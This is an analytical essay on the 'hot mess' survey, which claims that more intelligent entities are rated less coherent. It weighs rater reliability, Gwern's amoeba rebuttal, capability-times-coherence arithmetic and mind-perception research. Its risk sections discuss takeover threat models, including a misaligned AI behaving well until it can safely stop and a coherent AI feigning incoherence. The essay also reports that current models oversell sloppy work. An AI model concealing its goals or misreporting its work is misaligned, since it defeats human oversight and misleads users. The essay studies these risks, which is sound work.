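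The most impressive results come from people who have watched someone for months. *Predicting Intellectual Ability and Scholastic Outcomes with a Single Item* (2014) used records of 157 children from two preschools in Berkeley, California. Teachers who had worked with a child for at least five months sorted 100 cards by how well each described the child, and one card read "high intellectual capacity". That card's position correlated with IQ at 0.56 at age four, 0.69 at age eleven and 0.67 at age eighteen. It helped to predict IQ at eighteen even after the researchers accounted for IQ at four, so the teachers had noticed something that the early test missed.

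These teachers had training, a card-sorting procedure that they had practised, and children of the same age to compare. The survey's raters had an email and 60 incommensurable things. The cues differ too. Articulate speech is informative about people, but ants and governments don't have any, and a language model has plenty of it because its developers trained it on human text. (GPT-3's fluency evidently didn't dazzle the raters who placed it below an oak tree.)

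Averaging the rankings of quite poor judges can produce a much more accurate ranking. Suppose that each of six raters correlates with the truth at only 0.3. If their rankings correlate with one another at 0.1, the average of the six correlates with the truth at 0.6, because their separate errors largely cancel. If they correlate with one another at 0.8, the average reaches only 0.33, because the raters mostly make the same mistakes. So disagreement about coherence does not by itself make the average ranking worthless. But the studies above don't show how well individual judgments of coherence correlate with the truth, because they all compared judged intelligence with measured intelligence.

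### How accurately people judge animals

Lay raters get the broad order of animal intelligence right but make odd mistakes within it. In Nakajima's (1992) *Evaluation of Animal "Intelligence" by University Students*, 117 students scored 60 kinds of animal out of 100. The scores rose roughly from the amoeba to the chimpanzee, in line with the traditional ladder of nature. But the students put the Japanese monkey above the gorilla and the orangutan, and the shark above the mole.

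Laboratory tests contradict the monkey's ranking. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined published results from nine kinds of problem, such as sliding food off a bent wire or choosing which of several crossed strings is tied to a treat. Great apes significantly outperformed the other primates. The students may have favoured the animal they knew best.

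Even the broad order is less secure than it seems, since the students may have been reproducing the ladder. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* lists several tasks, including delaying gratification and tracking hidden objects, on which some birds perform about as well as monkeys and apes. Raters who score animals by their closeness to humans would miss this.

One way round the problem is to hide the animal's identity. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) described the behaviour of four animals in the wild without naming them. Two of them, a squirrel monkey and a macaw, each have a little over three billion neurons, and the other two, an owl monkey and a grey parrot, each have about half as many. Seventy-seven online workers rated the behaviours without knowing the neuron counts. Overall they rated the two animals with more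 neurons as more intelligent, and they did not favour the monkeys over the birds.

That is encouraging, but most of the difference came from tool use, and the researchers had found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, although grey parrots do so in captivity. The workers were therefore partly rating what zoologists had happened to write down. Neuron count is also only a stand-in for intelligence, and AI Impacts calls the method unvalidated. AI Impacts also describes an earlier study of primates that provides better support. In that study, the number of published reports of behaviours such as tool use and social learning correlated at 0.7 with laboratory performance. Field observations do carry information about ability, at least when they come from many primatologists.

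AI Impacts also points out that most studies of human intelligence use students, who differ relatively little from one another, so judges have to detect small differences. Differences between species are larger and should be easier to see. This supports the survey's ranking of a person above a sloth. It gives less support to the downward slopes that Sohl-Dickstein found within each category, some of which depend on distinguishing one company or image model from another.

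### Whose judgment counts

Hägele and colleagues called their raters experts in a blog post but described them only as "human subjects" in the paper. Whether this difference matters depends on which argument the judgments are meant to support.

Philosophers have debated a similar question since about 2001, when some of them began testing philosophers' intuitions on the general public and reporting that the answers varied. Many philosophers replied that the public was the wrong group to ask, as it would be for a question about physics. In *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* (2010), Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues objected that training improves intuition only under certain conditions, including clear feedback, which philosophers rarely get. A philosopher who misjudges a thought experiment may never find out, unlike a chess player who misjudges a position and loses the game.

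Timothy Williamson answered in 2011 that philosophers learn to read cases closely and notice which details matter, and that it would be surprising if this made no difference to their verdicts. He thought the critics needed evidence that it didn't. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman supplied some the following year. They gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and other people, and found that the order of the dilemmas influenced the philosophers at least as much as the others. This doesn't refute Williamson on every kind of case, but it shows that a relevant doctorate doesn't guarantee steadier judgment.

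The survey's raters had useful feedback on some of the listed items, because people who train AI models find out daily what the models can and can't do. They also see how models fail, which teaches them things a passer-by wouldn't know. For example, Sohl-Dickstein observed that the language models of 2023 almost never misbehaved because of a clear rival goal, and that their misbehaviour often depended on trivial details of phrasing.

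A neuroscientist who records from the visual cortex of mice has no special experience judging whether ants work at cross-purposes, and a machine-learning researcher learns about governments from the news, like everyone else. An entomologist or a political scientist would know far more of the relevant facts, but even they would never have had a coherence ranking checked, because there is no agreed answer to check it against.

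Specialists' judgments of animal minds also resemble the public's more than one might hope. In the survey reported in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, animal-behaviour researchers were more likely to attribute emotions to species more closely related to humans, although 81% said such closeness was "not at all necessary". The public shows the same pattern. *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness* found that conservationists rated ravens and octopuses unusually high, and suggests they may have relied on widely publicised findings as much as on their own experience. Emotion and consciousness differ from coherence, but if specialists remain close to popular opinion on those after years of fieldwork, machine learning researchers probably will too when they rank an ant's coherence.

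The argument from shared concepts doesn't require expertise of this sort, only raters who use the words as they are used in the risk argument. Machine-learning researchers are a reasonable choice because they are among the people who make and dispute the risk argument. But the raters' disagreement about coherence is a bigger problem for the argument from shared concepts, because averaging six people's ratings reduces noise only if they are all rating the same attribute, and they may not share a concept of coherence.

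## The case that coherence ratings say little about danger

Even if the six coherence raters shared a concept of coherence and put all 60 entities in the right order, many people who worry about AI would still worry, because they think an incoherent agent can do enormous damage.

### The amoeba argument

The best-known version of this reply comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, in the LessWrong comments on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Gwern reconstructs the inference from the survey like this:

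1. A more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also the more coherent of the two.
2. More powerful agents are less coherent, as the survey indicates.
3. So more powerful agents can't harm weaker ones.
4. Humans will be weaker than a superintelligent AI, so it can't harm them.

Gwern doesn't dispute step 2 because he thinks step 1 is false. Humans may be millions of times less coherent than amoebas, yet they constantly kill amoebas by washing their hands or pouring bleach down the drain, mostly without thinking about them. Gwern has also broken thermostats that controlled the temperature perfectly. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, but its laws still bind Sohl-Dickstein and most of his readers.

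Gwern also rewrites the opening of Sohl-Dickstein's post from an amoeba's point of view. The amoeba describes the fear that a human told to maximise hygienic food production will wipe out amoebas with bleach and soap. It objects that this assumes humans are supercoherent, runs a survey in which cleverer creatures are rated less coherent, and concludes that humans probably won't pursue a misaligned goal. The parody follows the original almost word for word, so anyone who rejects the amoeba's conclusion has to explain why the original reasoning is better.

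However, Step 1 is stronger than anything Sohl-Dickstein (2023) wrote. He concluded that people should worry less about one kind of catastrophe and expected incoherent systems to cause harms closer to industrial accidents or misinformation. Gwern anticipates a retreat to the weaker premise that an incoherent agent is less dangerous than its power alone would suggest. Anyone who defends that premise has to work out how much less dangerous the agent is, and how fast incoherence must grow to outweigh the growth in power.

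The amoeba is also an awkward example, because amoebas are thriving. Gwern mentions in the same comment that they live everywhere people do, including on and inside human bodies. The example proves that a less coherent agent can kill more coherent ones, which is enough to refute step 1, but the worry about AI is that humans might die out or permanently lose control. Gorillas are a closer parallel. A reader of Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* remarked that people sabotage themselves and still decide the fate of gorillas and trees. Humans have brought gorillas close to extinction by hunting them and clearing their forests, without needing a consistent plan to get rid of them.

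*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls Gwern's comment a sufficient refutation of the 2023 post. It adds that, if the survey shows anything interesting, it is that coherence as the raters understood it is "unrelated" to the ability to cause harm. This goes too far, because nobody asked the raters for the ranking by harm that we would need to support it. Congress and the amoebas show only that low coherence doesn't prevent harm.

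### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein's formula, in which effectiveness is roughly raw capability times the share of it applied coherently, makes Gwern's point more precise. An entity with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 50% has an effectiveness of 50. The second is more effective as long as it applies more than 9% of its capability coherently. In general, effectiveness rises whenever capability grows by a larger factor than the coherent share shrinks.

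The survey collected only rankings, which are not enough to determine whether this condition holds. The table gives invented figures for three entities under two assumptions about how steeply coherence falls.

| Raw capability | Coherent share, shallow fall | Effectiveness | Coherent share, steep fall | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 89% | 8.9 | 5% | 0.5 |
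| 100 | 88% | 88 | 0.4% | 0.4 |

Perfect raters would produce the same ranking for intelligence and the same ranking for coherence whether the fall in coherence with intelligence was shallow or steep. The most intelligent entity would rank last for coherence either way, but it would be nearly a hundred times as effective as the least intelligent one if the fall were shallow, and less than half as effective if it were steep.

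One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests that the share might fall while effectiveness rises because a more intelligent agent has more courses of action to choose from. Choosing well from a larger set is harder, so the agent's best possible performance grows faster than its typical performance. For example, a person who runs the heater with the window open looks disorganised, but a thermostat doesn't, because it has no control over the window. Gwern makes a similar point about regret, which measures how far an agent's results fall short of the best it could have achieved. An amoeba has a short life and few choices, so even the ideal policy would hardly improve on what it does. A human can fall much further short because they have decades in which to miss opportunities.

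Sohl-Dickstein concedes that this may happen, but thinks experiments can settle the matter and writes that researchers "can (and should)" measure effective capability. Gwern doubts that anyone can separate the two factors, since a realistic estimate of an agent's power already accounts for whatever the agent loses through incoherence. If an AI system completes a week-long software project, that result already reflects any ability it wasted on the way, so anyone who then marks down its power for incoherence counts the same loss twice.

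Another commenter proposes replacing "intelligence" in the classic arguments for AI risk with a "general competence factor", defined as intelligence times coherence, and thinks the arguments then survive the objection. They do, but the first step becomes harder to establish. It is now the prediction that developers will build machines with superhuman general competence, and a machine could have superhuman intelligence without that.

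### Influence and human-level coherence

Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the same discussion that people should ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment instead of how coherent it is. Humans may be a hot mess, but they build helicopters and roads, which would almost never arise by accident. On this view, the danger is a large influence directed at an outcome that people can't choose. The system has to pursue objectives, but these can be numerous and complicated, and it doesn't have to pursue them "inflexibly".

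Langosco would also replace "intelligence" with how good an entity is at going out into the world and getting more of what it wants. Sohl-Dickstein told his raters to ignore that ability, so neither of his rankings measures the quality Langosco considers dangerous.

Being "directed at an outcome" requires some coherence, since a system that built a road on Monday and dug it up on Tuesday would have little lasting influence. But another commenter thinks that "human levels of coherence will do fine" for a second intelligent species to kill or confine humans. Supercoherence, as Sohl-Dickstein defines it, is far above that level. Many quarrelsome and inconsistent governments have conquered their neighbours. The commenter who proposed the "general competence factor" denies that most work on AI risk assumes more coherent machines, and is planning for AI systems about as messy as people, at least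 at first.

Jakub asks readers to imagine giving Congress, or a random person, the power to achieve almost anything. Jakub expects either would still pursue useful intermediate goals effectively, so an agent would need to be only somewhat coherent to behave as the risk argument describes. But the example assumes the power, and an argument about takeover has to explain how the machine acquires it.

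Part of the disagreement may come from using "coherence" for two qualities, which a commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* suggests calling relative and absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with how well it could coordinate them after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is its ability to put many things together at all. Google probably has less relative coherence now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do vastly more. In the formula above, the share resembles relative coherence, and the product is closer to absolute coherence. The survey's "hot mess" wording refers to relative coherence, but an agent needs absolute coherence to overpower anyone.

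### Selection for coherence in training and markets

Even if smarter animals and institutions are less coherent, the machines AI developers build may not follow that pattern. The commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* who is planning for messy AI systems also argues that when developers train systems to do things for people, they generally train them to be coherent. An incoherent system would struggle to take over the world, but it would also struggle to win customers and might not even get through training. Grace also lists economic value first among the reasons to expect goal-directed superhuman AI, and adds that training may produce goal-directed systems that nobody intended to create.

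This argument had become more concrete by 2026, when a critic of that year's "Hot Mess" paper found its premise ridiculous because the industry was so eager to do well on the benchmark from METR, an evaluation group that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Another participant in the same thread conceded that developers could make a system better at almost every familiar kind of problem without teaching it to break an unfamiliar one into parts it can solve. Such a system might outperform most people at most tasks and still fail at anything long and new. The participant thought this hardly mattered, because AI companies explicitly want systems that can break down unfamiliar problems.

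Sohl-Dickstein gives reasons to expect less coherence from training. He argues that requiring a system to act only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which gets harder to satisfy as the system becomes more complex. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, doesn't usually supply a fixed goal either, because the model often learns from data that earlier versions of itself generated and trains alongside other models that are also changing. Selection can also favour wasteful traits. Peacocks, for example, evolved tails that help a male outcompete other males but make the species as a whole less fit.

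Hägele and colleagues state the point about constraints mathematically. They write that, among all systems that change over time according to some rule, those that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero", which roughly means that a system picked at random has no chance of being one. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes this sentence and objects, using an answer from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero. Language models write grammatical English anyway, because their developers don't pick systems at random.

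Sohl-Dickstein accepted this in 2026 and said it was his point, since developers have to work for nearly every property they want. He added that they work very hard to make their systems fail less often, but make no comparable effort to influence whether the remaining failures are consistent or erratic. This is a good answer to part of the selection argument. A system that completes 99 out of 100 month-long projects is coherent by any ordinary standard, but it could still fail the hundredth through confusion. Competition gives us more reason to expect steady work on assigned tasks than steady pursuit of a goal that nobody assigned. Still, a system that can work steadily for a month could use that ability for either.

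### What incoherence would still change

If capable systems turned out to be incoherent, people might get more warning. A supercoherent system with a slightly wrong goal could cooperate until that goal conflicted with human interests. Sohl-Dickstein writes that incoherence "will be obvious at every stage of development". Developers who can see that a system is erratic can decline to put it in charge of anything important. Amoebas had no such option, because they could not test humans or switch them off.

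Jakub doubts that the signs would be so obvious, and asks whether anyone could see at every stage that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, was incoherent. He adds that an extremely clever and coherent system could pretend to be incoherent. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes sloppy work and overselling by current AI models, and says these problems are more common and more visible on very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. People who assign only short, simple tasks will see less of them. Overselling also makes other failures harder to notice, because the user has to discover that the work is worse than the model's description of it, so incoherence is a useful warning mainly to people who check the work.

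The effects of incoherent failures may also largely cancel out. In 2026 Sohl-Dickstein argued that if an erratic model pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would vary between copies of the model and over time. If 10,000 copies each push an outcome by one unit in the same direction, the total is 10,000. If each picks one of two directions at random, most of the pushes cancel and the typical total is 100, the square root of 10,000. But copies of a model have had the same training, so their errors may be far from independent. Even if the errors were independent, many harms, such as those from chemical leaks, wouldn't cancel.

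Gwern compares the problem to insurance. If the cost of each policy typically varies by $1,000, independently of the others, the total cost typically varies by $10,000 for 100 policies and by $100,000 for 10,000 policies. The larger business has ten times the variation in dollars, though it is a much smaller percentage of the total. Similarly, a more powerful agent's worst accidents could become more destructive even if accidents make up a smaller share of what it does.

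The multiplication formula can also understate how much incoherence hinders a system. Suppose a takeover plan has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, and a system has a 99% chance of staying on course at each one. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000, even though it applies 99% of its ability coherently. People finish long projects because they notice their lapses and go back to work. A machine that could do the same would need far less consistency. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the machine can recover from its lapses, which the survey didn't cover.

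Incoherent AI might also cause a different kind of harm. Anthropic contrasts systematic misalignment with failure through unpredictable, self-undermining behaviour. Its blog post gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. A meltdown would be a disaster, but it wouldn't end humanity. But according to Jakub, Sohl-Dickstein later called it worryingly plausible that people could lose control of a collection of hot messes.

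### Which risk arguments need a stable goal

The arguments for AI risk differ in how much they would lose if coherence really did fall as capability rose.

| Argument | What has to stay consistent | Effect of falling coherence |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence takes over as a step towards one goal | One goal, throughout a long campaign | Much weaker |
| A misaligned system behaves well until it can safely stop | The goal and the concealment, through training and use | Much weaker |
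| AI systems with mixed motives gain power as human groups do | Enough common purpose for long projects | Weaker if coherence drops well below human levels |
| Far more capable systems reshape the world to suit themselves | Some preferences, and a habit of acting on them | Little change |
| A powerful system causes a vast accident | Nothing | Possibly stronger |
| People use AI to kill or dominate other people | Obedience to those people | Weaker if the system is unreliable |

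The four-step argument that Sohl-Dickstein set out to test belongs in the first row. The fourth row is the case made by the commenter who distinguished relative from absolute coherence. If you live next to an anthill, are more capable than the colony, and have some opinions about how things should be, the ants' opinions won't matter for long, even if you have no grand project. The commenter doubts that even humans have one goal that all their projects increasingly serve, but still thinks that creating superhuman AI any time soon would probably be a catastrophe.

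Sohl-Dickstein himself lists several dangers of the last kind that he finds at least as plausible as misaligned superintelligence. In one, every side in a world war uses AI to target civilians with weapons of mass destruction. In another, a state orders a well-aligned superintelligence to make everyone compliant forever. Incoherence would offer some protection in the second case, because the superintelligence would have to carry out the order reliably for generations.

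If coherence really does fall as intelligence rises, that would therefore matter most to people whose worry rests on the first two rows. Even they could reply that the trend reverses at higher levels of intelligence. One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* expects coherence to emerge only somewhere above the level of the average human, but admits to disliking this belief because no experiment possible at the time could have tested it.

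## The case that ratings describe the rater's concepts

The 2023 survey's ranking of ants, companies and machines may be better evidence about the scientists who did the ranking than about the things they ranked. On this view, a survey about minds shows how people sort things, and the same people can sort the same things in a different order when asked a different question. People who cite the survey and people who call it irrelevant to danger both tend to assume that the ranking describes the things themselves.

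*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) goes further, treating sentience and consciousness as "semantic labels" that people place on entities, not as facts about those entities. The case against the survey needs only the weaker claim that the answers depend heavily on which labels the researchers offer.

### How many dimensions people see in minds

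*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) is the best-known study of this kind. Visitors to a website compared 13 characters, including a frog, a baby, an adult woman, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey applied a single question, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain, to all 78 possible pairs. Eighteen surveys were about mental capacities and six were about personal judgments, such as which character the visitor liked more. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

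Gray and colleagues then used factor analysis to reduce the long list of ratings to a few underlying scales, or factors, each combining capacities that rose and fell together from one character to the next. They found two factors. Experience, which covers capacities such as hunger, fear and joy, accounted for 88% of the variation, and Agency, which covers capacities such as self-control, memory and planning, accounted for another 8%. Visitors rated God high on Agency and low on Experience. The two factors also predicted the visitors' moral attitudes. Agency correlated at 0.82 with how much they thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death, and Experience at 0.85 with how painful they would find it to harm the character.

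Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, reversed the task. In three of their four studies, each person rated just one entity, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. In the other study, each person rated a beetle and a robot side by side. All four studies produced three factors, which Weisman and colleagues named body (hunger, pain, tiredness), heart (guilt, pride, self-restraint) and mind (remembering, seeing, working toward a goal).

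Weisman and colleagues think the two methods answer different questions. Suppose one group compares a dog with a robot for joy, another compares them for pain, and both put the dog first. Ratings of joy and pain are then correlated across characters, even if nobody thinks the two capacities are closely related. Weisman's method instead uses disagreement between people about a single entity. If the people who credit a beetle with pain also credit it with hunger, but are no more likely to credit it with guilt, they probably see pain and hunger as related to each other but not to guilt. When Weisman and colleagues repeated the original study with 248 new people, they got the original two factors, so neither result is a fluke.

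*Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) found only one dimension. Psychology students rated every entity on a long list that included a rock, a chair, Siri, Google, the United Nations and an adult human. In each of four studies, one factor explained 80% to 85% of the variation.

In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) found three dimensions, and sometimes five. When Malle added more capacities to the list, Agency split into two parts, one covering moral judgment and control over one's own thinking, and the other covering perceiving, remembering and communicating.

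| Survey | What each person did | Entities | Capacities | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Compared characters on one capacity at a time | 13 | 18 | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues | Rated one or two entities on every capacity | 2 to 21 | 40 | 3 |
| Malle, first study | Rated one entity on every capacity | 16 | 28 | 3 |
| Tzelios and colleagues | Rated every entity on every capacity | 40 to 43 | 6 to 9 | 1 |

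Part of the disagreement is about how to count factors. Gray and colleagues kept any factor that explained more of the variation than an average capacity does. With 18 capacities, the average share is 5.6%, so Agency qualified with 8%. Three of the four studies by Tzelios and colleagues used only six capacities, which makes the average share 16.7%, so a factor that explained 8% would not have qualified.

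Tzelios and colleagues used nine other tests. One is based on a stick broken at random into as many pieces as there are capacities. A second factor counts only if its share of the variation is larger than the second-longest piece's average share of the stick. For 18 pieces, that share is about 14%. The second factor in the 2007 data explains less than that, so by this test even those data have only one dimension.

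The choice of entities also affects how strongly the capacities seem to be correlated. A chair scores at the bottom on every capacity and an adult scores near the top, so adding more objects like chairs to the list makes the correlations look stronger.

The number of dimensions may reflect how capacities go together in the world as well as how the questionnaire was designed. Animals that remember and plan also get hungry, because their brains are in bodies that need food. People who put memory and hunger on one scale may be describing animals accurately, and it is hard to tell from a survey of ordinary creatures whether they are doing that or following a habit of thought. Robots and AI systems help because they don't have the usual combinations of capacities. Malle found robots particularly useful for this because nobody has settled what their minds are really like, and compares them to a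 projection screen for people's general ideas about minds. If that is right, ratings of AI are unusually poor evidence about AI, though unusually good evidence about the raters.

### Why perceived agency rises with intelligence

The Agency factor consists of self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. We would expect an intelligent creature to be good at most of these. For the planning question, respondents judged which character was more capable of making plans and working toward goals. If a survey used this factor to test whether more intelligent entities are better at pursuing goals, the answer would be "yes" almost by definition.

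Gray and colleagues published each capacity's loadings, which are its correlations with the two factors, Experience and Agency. Multiplying two capacities' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives an estimate of the correlation between them. Thought has loadings of 0.68 on Experience and 0.73 on Agency, and planning has 0.55 and 0.82, so their estimated correlation is 0.68 × 0.55 + 0.73 × 0.82, or about 0.97. The characters that people considered best at thinking were almost exactly the ones they considered best at planning and working toward goals. Self-control, which is probably the capacity on the list closest to coherence, has an estimated correlation of 0.83 with thought.

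Sohl-Dickstein's raters also answered a question about goals, and entities rated as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Someone who had read only this 2023 survey could conclude that more intelligent entities are worse at pursuing goals, the opposite of what they could conclude from the 2007 survey alone.

The two results are compatible because the earlier question was about what a character is capable of, while the 2023 question was about how well an entity's behaviour as a whole fits a consistent set of goals. A woman can make plans and resist temptation even if she seldom does either, and a frog can do very little of both. But on the 2023 question, every resolution the woman breaks counts against her, and the frog doesn't make resolutions. The same rater could therefore put the woman above the frog on the earlier question and below it on the later one without being inconsistent.

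"Almost by definition" needs some qualification. The link between goal pursuit and self-control is very strong when researchers average many people's ratings and compare characters, but much weaker when they compare individuals' ratings of a single entity. The 2007 loadings imply a correlation of 0.89 between planning and self-control. For the first study by Weisman and colleagues, in which each person rated either a beetle or a robot, the same calculation gives about 0.30 between working toward a goal and exercising self-restraint. It gives 0.56 for their last study, which covered 21 entities. People can evidently imagine something that works toward a goal without self-restraint, but they find few examples when comparing frogs, babies and adults.

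Researchers also disagree about what to call the ability to plan. Gray and colleagues count it as agency, and Malle counts it as mental regulation. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) groups it with reasoning and calls the combination intelligence. A headline that people see more "agency" in smarter machines may therefore mean little more than that people see those machines as more intelligent.

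*Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* (Takahashi, Ban and Asada, 2016) comes closest to testing the link directly. In the study, 500 Japanese adults judged seven targets: an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god. Each person rated the targets on the 18 capacities from 2007 and on 21 scales between opposite adjectives, such as "irrational" and "rational". One factor in the adjective ratings, which Takahashi and colleagues named "intelligence", correlated at 0.75 with agency.

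That figure is less impressive than it looks. In this study, hunger and pain had negative loadings on agency, so a target scored higher on agency if raters thought it less capable of feeling them. The adjective "biological" also had a negative loading on "intelligence". Both factors therefore separate gods and computers from babies and frogs, and would correlate for that reason even if nobody connected planning with being clever. The loadings on agency also weaken the study's finding that Japanese raters gave robots and supercomputers more agency than adult humans. Takahashi and colleagues suggest this may reflect a cultural readiness to see minds in objects, but it may partly reflect a belief that machines don't get hungry.

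The individual adjectives are more useful because two of them, "rational" and "regular", resemble coherence. By the same calculation as before, ratings of "intelligent" correlated at roughly 0.7 with "rational" and 0.5 with "regular", so coherence, as measured by these words, seems to rise with intelligence. But "intelligent" also correlated at about 0.6 with "nice", which suggests that some of the raters' answers reflected general approval. Approval could also affect answers about Sohl-Dickstein's phrase "hot mess", because it is an insult.

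### How people rate AI systems

If ratings of AI depend heavily on the raters' concepts, they should sometimes differ from what the systems can do. The most detailed survey, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), showed each of 975 Americans 13 entities from a list of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. It measured agency as the average of two ratings from 0 to 100, one for making plans and working towards goals and the other for self-control.

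A rock scored 4 and an adult human scored 94. The AI systems ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, Meta's program for playing the strategy game Diplomacy. They all scored above a rock, a plate and a hard drive but below an ant.

The participants had just read that Cicero could negotiate, cooperate and deceive well enough to compete with the best human players, that AlphaZero played chess, Go and shogi better than any human, and that AgentGPT could break complex instructions into subtasks and carry them out. If they judged agency by planning alone, it is hard to see how they could rate an ant higher than any of the three. But an ant finds its own food and defends its colony without anyone giving it a task, so a rater who thinks of agency as acting on one's own initiative could reasonably rate the ant higher.

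Some comparisons between machines are harder to defend. Sophia, a humanoid robot, was described as able to hold simple conversations and make humanlike gestures, and ChatGPT as able to answer questions on a wide range of topics. Participants rated Sophia slightly higher on agency than ChatGPT, most likely because Sophia has a face. But Cicero and AlphaZero, the systems with the best evidence of long-range planning, received the two highest scores. The ratings seem to reflect both what the machines could do and what they looked like.

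Perceived agency didn't follow intelligence perfectly here either. Cicero scored about the same as a human toddler, and an ant scored clearly higher than Cicero. Toddlers, unlike ants, can talk, but they are known for lacking self-control, which made up half of the score. The descriptions may also have helped the ant, since participants read about its teamwork in building nests, while the toddler's description mentioned walking and talking in simple sentences.

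Participants also separated agency from responsibility for harm. Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how much blame it would deserve for a bad outcome. Tesla's self-driving car scored highest of the AI systems, about the same as a chimpanzee, and Cicero scored near the bottom. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people were thinking about how much damage each system could do. If so, neither an agency rating nor a coherence rating is a good substitute for asking people about danger.

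The other large survey shows how ratings of AI have changed over time. Anthis and colleagues questioned 1,232 American adults in late 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 in April and May 2023. People attributed significantly more mental capacities to AI in the second survey, and one in five thought that some existing AI system was sentient. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, so people had better machines to judge. A Google engineer had also made headlines around the world by insisting that the company's chatbot was sentient, and many respondents may have been reacting to the news. The results can't separate these two causes because the questions were about AI in general.

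Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment in which ratings did respond somewhat to evidence. People gave ChatGPT higher ratings for both agency and experience after reading just three prompts and its answers. This suggests that the ratings are easy to change, but not that they become more accurate.

*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the survey ran again in 2025, but presents its trend in perceived mind only up to 2023. The published ratings are of systems much less capable than the agents people use now. Someone who placed ChatGPT below an ant in 2024 may have been right about ChatGPT as it was then, and today's agents may deserve a different answer even if the rater's concept of agency hasn't changed.

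Ratings can also be useful without being accurate. Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 people what mental states a language model had, then let them revise their decisions using a model's advice. People who attributed more intelligence to the model were much more likely to take the advice, while those who attributed more experience to it were somewhat less likely to. Such ratings are therefore useful to a company that wants to know whether customers will trust its chatbot, but finding out what the chatbot will do requires observing it.

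### Three questions in one

Sohl-Dickstein's three phrasings of his coherence question combine a single fixed utility function, consistent goals and freedom from self-undermining. These usually go together in a well-run life, but it is easy to think of cases where they don't.

| Invented case | Single fixed utility function? | Consistent goals? | Free of self-undermining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock on a hillside | Only trivially | It has none | Yes |
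| A moth that circles a porch lamp until it dies | Plausibly, since one rule predicts it | Hard to say | No |
| A violinist who retrains happily as a nurse | No, because her aims changed | Yes, at any given time | Yes |
| A gardener who loves his plants and drowns them | Yes | Yes | No |

A rater who focuses on the utility function will rank the moth well above the violinist, and one who focuses on self-undermining will do the opposite. If three raters took each approach, the moth and the violinist would end up side by side in the average ranking, even though all six raters had placed them far apart. Something like this could explain why the coherence rankings differed so much while the intelligence rankings were fairly similar.

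The phrasings also give different reasons to expect a relationship with intelligence. A creature that learns will often discover new things to want, so its behaviour will be harder to fit to one fixed function. That would lower its score on the first phrasing even if it became better at everything it tried. Learning new aims doesn't require a creature to undermine itself, so its score on the last phrasing might stay level or rise. But a rater could count a change of aims as self-undermining, for example if the violinist had just borrowed money for a better violin.

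The difference matters considerably for the argument about misaligned superintelligence. A low score on the first phrasing is evidence against a single-minded machine, but it is hardly any evidence against a machine that gains power while pursuing a shifting collection of projects.

### Rival explanations of the fall in coherence

Even if all six raters had understood the question the same way, there would be several possible explanations for why the more intelligent entities ranked lower, some about the raters and some about the entities.

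One explanation is that simple behaviour is easier to model. We can perfectly describe a ball rolling downhill as minimising its potential energy, but nobody thinks the ball is trying to get anywhere. Raters trying to judge how well a utility function explains an entity may instead judge how short the explanation would be. One reader of the survey imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that releases water. The oak won't pull the lever when it is dry, whereas a rat probably would learn to. If coherence means doing what serves your goals, the rat should rate higher. The oak still *feels* more coherent because its behaviour takes so little to describe.

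On this explanation, raters would have produced much the same ranking if asked "How easy is this entity to predict?" Their answers would then give almost no evidence about whether clever machines will pursue goals consistently, since a machine can be extremely hard to predict in detail and still reliably win at chess.

Alternatively, capable entities may really waste more of their potential because they have more options to get wrong, as when a person runs the heater with the window open. The raters would then have been describing a real feature of those entities.

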